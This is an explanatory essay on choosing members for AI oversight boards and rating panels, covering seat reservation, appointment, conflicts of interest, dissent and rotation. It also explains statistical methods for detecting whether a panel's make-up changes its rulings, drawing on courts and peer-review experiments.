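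Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of the OpenAI bodies with some responsibility for safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI had just dismissed the three writers from its safety staff, and they warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Their account is one side of a dispute. But if they are right, no choice of members will fix the problem, because overseers depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong.

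### Seats by viewpoint, profession, region or lot

A board can combine these four ways of reserving seats, and each has a different weakness:

| Seats by | Case for | Case against | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Someone on the board will raise arguments the majority would miss | Somebody must certify who holds which view, and members may act as delegates | Strong evidence from courts that appointees of different parties vote differently; no test on an AI board |
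| Profession | Members understand the technical or legal question | A specialist may spread her leaning along with her knowledge | One study of specialist judges; little evidence that mixing specialties changes ratings of AI answers |
| Region | Members know the language and context, and people abroad may accept rulings more readily | One person can't stand for a continent, and regional balance doesn't ensure political balance | Rater studies in which cultural zones differed on a minority of items |
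| Lot | The company can't handpick sympathizers | Members need training and time, and a board of 20 can't mirror a population on many traits | Theory and practice from citizens' assemblies |

The right way to choose members depends on what the board decides. A board that rules on whether a company followed its own safety policy needs people who can read technical evidence. For a board that decides what a chatbot may say about abortion, members' viewpoints and regions matter more. Choosing members by lot is easiest to defend for questions of value that the company has agreed to let the public settle, and experts can advise such a board without voting.

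To fill viewpoint seats, the appointing body could ask candidates to judge a dozen past cases in private, then choose people who disagreed with each other. This would measure the differences that matter for the board's work, whereas party labels mean little on an international board. It would also make it harder to mistake an appointment for an endorsement. But candidates who want the job may answer strategically.

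### Who appoints, and who has to step aside

The evidence that appointers matter is strong, though it comes from courts. US federal judges serve for life, yet the party of the president who chose them still predicts their votes. Protecting members after they are appointed therefore doesn't remove the influence of whoever chose them. A company that picks a sympathetic board may get the rulings it wants even if it then gives the board complete independence.

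Splitting the choice of members helps. One body could nominate and another confirm, as the Oversight Board and its trustees do, or several outside organizations could each fill a few seats. Letting members choose their successors keeps the company out but can reproduce the original mix for decades. The Oversight Board limits that risk by capping service at nine years and letting trustees reject candidates. Government appointment removes the company's influence but brings in politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a possible regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokers. If the United States creates one, the same question of who chooses the members will arise.

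AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers choose among licensed private auditors, because an auditor that wants more business has a reason to go easy on its client. The article instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers would then have good reason to assess the harms they cover accurately, but much less reason to look for harms that no policy covers.

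Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to write because so many AI experts have worked for, advised or taken money from the industry. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms for outside organizations that work inside AI companies to assess risks. Under these terms, no frontier AI company should own or govern such an organization, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The letter also calls for companies to host several of these organizations with different viewpoints and expertise.

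Whether the forum's own members differ enough is disputed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces overlapping board members, former AI company staff and shared donors among the forum's twelve organizations. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the forum's detailed independence standard and finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report to be invited back.

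Bak-Coleman writes as a hostile critic, and such ties don't prove that any evaluation was wrong. But even if every evaluator is honest, twelve organizations that hire from the same circles and share donors may also share blind spots, as AI judges from different developers do. Counting organizations would then overstate how many independent views a company is getting.

Conflict-of-interest rules affect the mix of people on a board. If a board bars everyone who has ever worked at an AI company, it will consist largely of academics, lawyers and campaigners, and may have nobody who has trained a frontier model. It seems better to bar anyone who is currently paid by an AI company, owns shares in one or is negotiating a job with one, to make former employees wait a year or two before joining, and to have members disclose older ties. A board can handle the remaining conflicts case by case. The Oversight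 Board's panelists declare theirs when they receive a case, which leaves a member with a tie to one company free to judge others. These recommendations are based on common practice in other fields, and nobody has measured how they change an AI board's rulings.

### One dissenting seat or two

A board that wants every panel of five to hear a minority viewpoint can easily reserve one seat for it. But a lone dissenter needs a rule to cite and someone outside the panel who might act on the objection, so the board should also adopt written standards and have all its members review each draft, as the Oversight Board does in standard cases.

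A second seat gives the dissenter an ally, like those in Asch's experiments, but it also changes results through counting alone. Suppose that members of the minority always vote for their side, and that each other member independently joins them 20% of the time:

| Minority seats on a panel of five | Chance that the minority's side wins |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| One | 18% |
| Two | 49% |

A minority with one seat on a five-member board needs two of the other four members to form a majority, while a minority with two seats needs only one of the other three and wins nearly half the time. Adding a second seat to encourage frank discussion therefore also substantially changes the board's decisions.

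Two guaranteed seats may also give a small group more than its share of the votes. If six of 20 board members hold the minority view, reserving two seats on every five-member panel raises their share from 30% to 40%. Each of them must also sit on a third of the cases, compared with 21% for everyone else. Reserving one seat lowers their share to 20%. A board could instead reserve one voting seat and let a second member of the minority join the discussion without a vote. The evidence for giving a dissenter an ally comes from laboratory experiments, while the evidence for seating a lone dissenter comes from courts, so a board should, if it can, try both arrangements on the same past cases before choosing.

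### Rotation and published disagreement

Some of the people Facebook consulted wanted permanent panels for particular subjects, such as hate speech. Members of a fixed panel learn the subject and decide similar cases alike, but if the panel is lopsided, it stays that way. If a board of 20 with six speech-protective members is divided at random into four fixed panels, there is a 51% chance that those six will hold a majority on at least one panel. That panel would decide its whole subject their way for years. With rotating panels, they would hold a majority in 13% of cases, but those cases would be spread across subjects.

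Appeals courts also rotate their judges, and group polarization is another argument against keeping the same people together. Neither the courts nor the polarization research shows that rotation improves an AI board's decisions. For technical subjects, a reasonable compromise is to rotate the voting members and keep a permanent specialist as an adviser. Similarly, a majority of an Oversight Board panel can ask a board member outside the panel for expert advice.

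A board member who wants their term renewed may try to please whoever makes that decision. The Oversight Board's nearly automatic renewals reduce this pressure, and a single long term would remove it. Staggering the terms prevents one appointer from replacing most of the board at once. These arguments also rest on analogies, mainly with judges and financial regulators.

The case for publishing disagreement is stronger, because without it nobody can check how a board's make-up affects its rulings. Just Security's founding board member notes that even the decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are secret. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes furthest toward openness, asking companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with company employees.

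A board can publish the vote count and the minority's reasons without naming dissenters, and after a delay it can give researchers each member's votes with codes in place of names. The main reason to keep names secret is dissenters' safety, which matters on a board that rules on posts by violent groups and governments. Members may also speak more freely in private if they can change their minds without seeming weak.

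The board should also make dissent easy. On the Oversight Board, whoever drafts the decision includes the minority's view. This saves dissenters the work of writing a separate opinion, which a dissenting appeals judge would face, but a member of the majority may end up wording their argument. Although all panelists must approve the draft, it would be safer to let dissenters write or edit their own paragraph, with help from staff.

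## Testing a panel for composition effects

A developer can test an existing panel in three ways. Recounting old votes as if the panel had a different mix of members measures the counting effect. Giving the same items to randomly formed panels measures the whole composition effect, including any influence members have on one another. Comparing members' private first votes with their final votes isolates that influence. Recounting takes the least work, so it makes sense to start there.

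### Replaying votes through other panels

In a replay, the developer takes votes that raters cast alone, forms every panel those votes allow and applies the usual counting rule. Suppose five type A raters and five type B raters have all judged the same four answers. The last four columns show how many of the possible three-person panels would flag each answer by majority:

| Answer | A's who flag it | B's who flag it | AAA | AAB | ABB | BBB |
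|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 76% | 58% | 30% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 70% | 42% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 67.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

For answer 3, seven of the ten trios of A's include at least two of the three who flag it, which gives 70%. The gap between all-A and all-B panels is 35 points, although individual A's and B's differ by only 20. No one changes a vote in a replay, so the whole gap is a counting effect. It comes entirely from answers 2 and 3, which are the ones the developer should read.

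Few working panels collect ten votes per answer, but a more limited check is possible with fewer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether a text or image supports a statement, included three of its own authors among its 21 raters, which could have biased the results. It therefore recalculated how much people disagreed without the authors' labels, which still left three to five labels on each of the 225 items. *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of AI evaluators, replaced one member of each three-person panel at a time with a synthetic label and recalculated the panel's reliability. Such checks show whether a result depends on a few individuals. To test the mix of groups, the developer needs votes from its pilot, or from about ten people per group who each independently judge a few hundred recent items.

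A replay should change only the panel's make-up. In Gordon and colleagues' study, 14% of classifications changed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data-labeling research, attributes those changes to the jury's make-up, but the prediction method also changed.

The developer should also decide in advance what result would count as a composition effect. Before comparing expert and lay rankings, Jha wrote down that if the two nearly matched, he would report no effect and stop, rather than keep adding models until one changed rank. Without such a rule, a developer who tries enough panel mixes will eventually find one that changes the result.

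### Giving the same items to different panels

A replay holds every vote fixed, so it can't show what happens when members talk. To find that out, the developer has to give the same items to separate panels, choosing the mix of each panel deliberately and drawing its members at random from each group.

Two panels with the same mix will also disagree, so the test needs a baseline. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured one by secretly duplicating a tenth of the submitted papers and splitting each paper's reviewers at random into two committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 23.0% slightly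 understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the rate is 26.6%.

Chance alone can make two panels disagree on 23% of items, so a developer that finds this much disagreement between a politically mixed panel and a conservative one can't yet attribute it to politics. The developer should give some items to two panels with the same mix and others to two panels with different mixes. If same-mix pairs disagree on 23% of items and different-mix pairs on 31%, the mix accounts for roughly 8 percentage points.

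The direction of the disagreements can also show whether one panel is consistently stricter than another, because a stricter panel would accept fewer of the disputed papers. At NeurIPS, one set of committees accepted 107 of the 203 disputed papers and the other accepted the remaining 96, about as even a split as one would expect from randomly formed committees. A split of 116 to 87 or wider would be hard to attribute to chance.

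Rare judgments are especially noisy. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A safety team whose raters flag 2% or 3% of answers can expect large differences between panels even when the raters' backgrounds are similar.

Reviewers' backgrounds can still matter. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) surveys experiments on peer review and concludes that evaluations depend systematically on who reviews the work and what they know about its subject.

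### A regression for individual votes

Random panels also supply individual votes, and a regression can show how each member's vote varies with the types of her colleagues. For a three-person panel, the simplest version is

vote = *a* + *b* × own type + *c* × colleagues' types + *d* × (own type × colleagues' types) + error

The vote is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Own type is 1 for an A, who leans toward flagging, and 0 for a B. Colleagues' types is the share of the other two members who are A's, so it can be 0, ½ or 1. The coefficients then mean the following:

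- *a* is how often a B flags beside two B's.
- *b* is how much more often an A flags than a B when both colleagues are B's.
- *c* is how much a B's flag rate rises when both colleagues are A's instead of B's.
- *c* + *d* is the same rise for an A.
- *d* is how much more strongly A's respond to their colleagues than B's do.

The panel effect is *c* for the B's and *c* + *d* for the A's. A positive value means that members vote more in line with their own leaning when more of the panel shares it. The interaction, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' effects, though it is easy to mistake for the size of the panel effect. In Sunstein and colleagues' table of judges' votes, treating Democratic appointees as the A's and fitting a line to the one-sided columns gives *c* = 14 points and *d* = 4. The panel effect is therefore 14 points for Republican appointees and 18 for Democratic appointees,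 not the 4 points that *d* alone would suggest.

This version can't separate dampening from amplification, because a straight line makes the two equal. They can be estimated separately by using one colleague of each type as the reference and giving "two A's" and "two B's" their own coefficients. The judges' votes then look less symmetrical. Dampening was 6 points and amplification 12 for Democratic appointees, compared with 9 and 5 for Republican appointees.

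Krauth (2025), in *Peers as treatments*, explains that when a lottery forms the groups, such coefficients measure the effect of replacing a randomly chosen colleague of one type with a randomly chosen colleague of another. If the A's in the pool are also older, the swap changes the panel's age as well as its politics, and the regression can't separate the two effects. The combined effect is enough for deciding whom to seat, since a developer also has to swap whole people, with all their traits.

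Interactions are hard to estimate. Krauth's example uses an experiment that randomly assigned American schoolchildren to classes. Replacing one girl with one boy lowered boys' math scores by an estimated 0.049 standard deviations and girls' by 0.019. Even with 2,196 children, the difference between those two effects could have been due to chance.

The usual regression software also treats votes as independent, which they are not when three people judge one item together. The developer should at least cluster its standard errors by item. *An Accurate Standard Error Estimation for Quadratic Exponential Logistic Regressions* (2025) goes further by including the judges' interaction in the model. Ignoring interaction can distort the estimates as well as their precision. When Lee and Cantwell (2024) allowed for interaction in *Valence and interactions in judicial voting*, their estimates of US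 Supreme Court justices' leanings differed from widely used ideology scores.

### The reflection problem

Members' votes move together both because members influence each other and because they saw the same item. Checking whether members vote the way their colleagues vote may seem simpler, but it doesn't separate these two causes.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are so bad that any rater flags them with probability 0.9, and the other half are so mild that any rater flags them with probability 0.1. Two raters judge the same answer without communicating. If the first rater flags it, it is probably a bad one, and the second flags it 82% of the time. If the first passes it, the second flags it only 18% of the time. The second rater is therefore 64 percentage points more likely to flag an answer the first flagged than one the first passed, even though neither influenced the other.

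The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. More observations of the same kind wouldn't help. *The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) also shows the problem in regressions, where regressing people's outcomes on their group's average outcome alone always gives a coefficient of exactly 1, whatever the people did.

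Random assignment helps because it means a colleague's type, unlike her vote, can't depend on the item. If a lottery decides whether an A or a B joins the panel, A's judge answers that are no worse on average than those B's judge. A difference in how the other members vote must then come from the colleague. Angrist warns that relying on whatever variation chance produces can give biased results, because randomly formed groups often resemble one another. He considers designs that deliberately vary the members' characteristics the strongest, though he adds that studies using them have found few effects large enough to matter socially. Developers therefore have a reason to set up equal numbers of AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB panels rather than leave the mix to chance.

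A lottery still does not show how the influence works. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguishes the effect of what others do from the effect of who they are. A rater may follow a colleague's vote, or she may word her views more carefully because a pharmacist is in the room, however the pharmacist votes. Fischman's estimate of about 40 percentage points per colleague's vote assumes that only the votes matter. Suppose replacing a B with an A raises the chance of a flag from that seat by 30 points and from another member by 6 points. Under Fischman's assumption, a flag from that seat then raises the other member's chance of flagging by 6/30, or 20 points.

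Some boards can't assign members to cases at random because every member hears every case. Holden, Keane and Lilley (2017), in *Peer Effects on the United States Supreme Court*, used two substitutes for random assignment. The first was absences, since a justice who is ill or steps aside changes the nine-member group for that case. The second was that justices tend to uphold rulings from the appeals court where they once sat, which shifts one vote for a reason that shouldn't directly affect the other eight. Using the first method, they found that replacing a justice with one who votes conservatively 10 percentage points more often made each colleague 1.6 points more likely to vote conservatively. Both methods rest on assumptions. Absences may not be random, for example, because a justice who steps aside over a financial interest may do so mostly in business cases.

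### Comparing first and final votes

A private first vote shows what a member thought of this particular item before anyone could influence her. The developer can then see who moved, and sort the changes by who else was on the panel. But people also change their minds when they simply look again, so some raters should vote twice without any discussion. In this invented example, type B raters voted alone, and a lottery then decided what they did next:

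| Between the two votes | First vote: share who flag | Final vote: share who flag |
|---|---|---|
| Looked again alone | 40% | 42% |
| Discussed with two B's | 40% | 39% |
| Discussed with two A's | 40% | 52% |

Having two A colleagues raised the B's flag rate by 10 points compared with looking again alone. This is dampening, because B's lean toward passing. Having two B colleagues lowered the rate by 3 points, which is amplification. The first column is also a check on the lottery, because a large difference in first votes between the rows would have meant that the groups differed from the start.

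*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) had no such comparison group. Reviewers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, gave more similar scores after they had read one another's reviews. But they had also read the authors' replies, and a good reply could have moved them all toward the same score. The study therefore can't fully attribute the convergence to the other reviewers, a limitation stated in the paper.

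In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues avoided the reflection problem by showing reviewers invented scores. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 medical school faculty members first scored research proposals alone, then saw scores attributed to fictitious colleagues from their own discipline or a different one. Because the scores were invented, a proposal's quality couldn't explain why a reviewer's new score moved toward them. Developers who copy the method should tell their raters afterward that the scores were invented.

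Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* reports that women in that experiment were 13.9% more likely than men to revise their scores, and that very highly cited reviewers revised theirs 24% less often than the rest. If raters behave the same way, a panel with equal numbers of men and women could end up closer to the men's initial views. To detect this shift, a developer would need to keep both the initial and the revised votes.

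The timing of the first vote matters because reviewers can change their minds before the discussion starts. Stelmakh and colleagues treated reviewers' initial scores as their opinions before discussion, but concede that a reviewer may have argued for a different position after reading the other reviews. Reviewers who opened the discussion had already moved slightly toward the average.

### How many items a test needs

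Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing the mix lowers the share of items a panel flags from 50% to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each mix judges its own set of items, the number needed per mix is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 items for each mix and 770 in all. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 items per mix.

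A developer with thousands of answers can run this test in a week if it keeps drawing new panels. If the same three people judge all 385 items, the test only compares those three people with another three, however many items they see. A board that issues 35 rulings a year would need 22 years, and its members and rules would change long before then. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment covered only 166 papers, so although it measured a disagreement rate of 25.9%, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 33%.

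If both mixes judge the same items, the test needs fewer of them, because differences between items no longer add noise. If the two panels disagree on 23% of items, as at NeurIPS, about 180 items are enough to detect a 10-point fall. On a 20-member board with panels of five, each member would judge about 90 practice cases. The board could use cases it shortlisted but never took up, so that members don't remember the outcome.

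A replay takes much less work. If all 20 members vote privately on 40 such cases, the board can calculate the result for each of the 15,504 possible panels of five. This would show how much the outcomes of those 40 cases depend on which members sit, but it would miss any effect that members have on each other's votes through discussion.

### When only the joint ruling is public

Many courts publish one ruling per panel without revealing how each judge voted. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* (Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig, 2025) shows that outsiders can still learn a good deal about individual judges' preferences. The study covers 1,739 asylum appeals submitted in 2007 to Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, where software assigns three judges to each case, mainly by language and workload.

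In the model, each appeal has a certain strength, and each judge would grant any appeal above her personal cutoff. A voting rule combines the three judges' cutoffs into one for the panel, which is the middle judge's cutoff under majority rule and the chair's if the chair dictates. Because judges rotate, each one sits with many different colleagues, and the pattern of rulings across panels shows which cutoffs and which rule fit best. For example, the same three judges rejected one appeal from Guinea and, six weeks later, sent another back for reconsideration. The main visible difference was who chaired. Under pure majority rule, the choice of chair would make no difference, so many such pairs would be evidence that the chair has extra power.

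In the best-fitting model, the chair's view decided about 45% of cases and the majority's view decided the rest, though the 45% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 17% to 77%. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would grant about 5% of comparable appeals if they decided alone, and Social Democrats would grant about 20%.

Hangartner and colleagues estimate that a different panel would have decided at least 8.4% of the cases differently. That figure assumes the judges agree on which appeals are stronger and disagree only about where to draw the line. If their views of the merits were unrelated, the share would be 26.9%. Hangartner and colleagues think the true share is closer to 8.4%, but they can't determine it from joint rulings. Knowing which rulings were 3–0 and which were 2–1 would help, even without names, so a board that publishes only its vote counts still helps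 researchers.

The method requires overlapping panels, assignment that doesn't depend on the merits of the case, and a record of who sat on each panel. Outsiders therefore can't use it on Meta's Oversight Board, which keeps its panelists' names secret. Even if the board released coded names, it would have too few decisions, since Hangartner and colleagues had more than eight times as many and could only roughly estimate the chair's power. The model also can't distinguish colleagues whom the chair persuaded from colleagues who didn't think the case was worth arguing about.

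### What to report

Published datasets often lack the records these tests need. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half gave no information about raters' demographics, and only three reported political leanings. Anyone who publishes a panel's results should include five things:

- Who was in the pool, with counts for each attribute that made a difference in the pilot, and how many people left or declined.
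- Who judged what, using anonymous IDs that stay the same across items, along with the assignment rule. Jha couldn't use the PRISM dataset to compare pools because no two people had rated the same item.
- Every individual vote, with private first votes kept separate from votes after discussion.
- The counting rule, including what happens to ties and whether anyone outside the panel can break them. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 datasets that used a simple majority and 27 that brought in additional raters from outside the original pool.
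- How the results change when the mix does, next to how much they change between two panels with the same mix.
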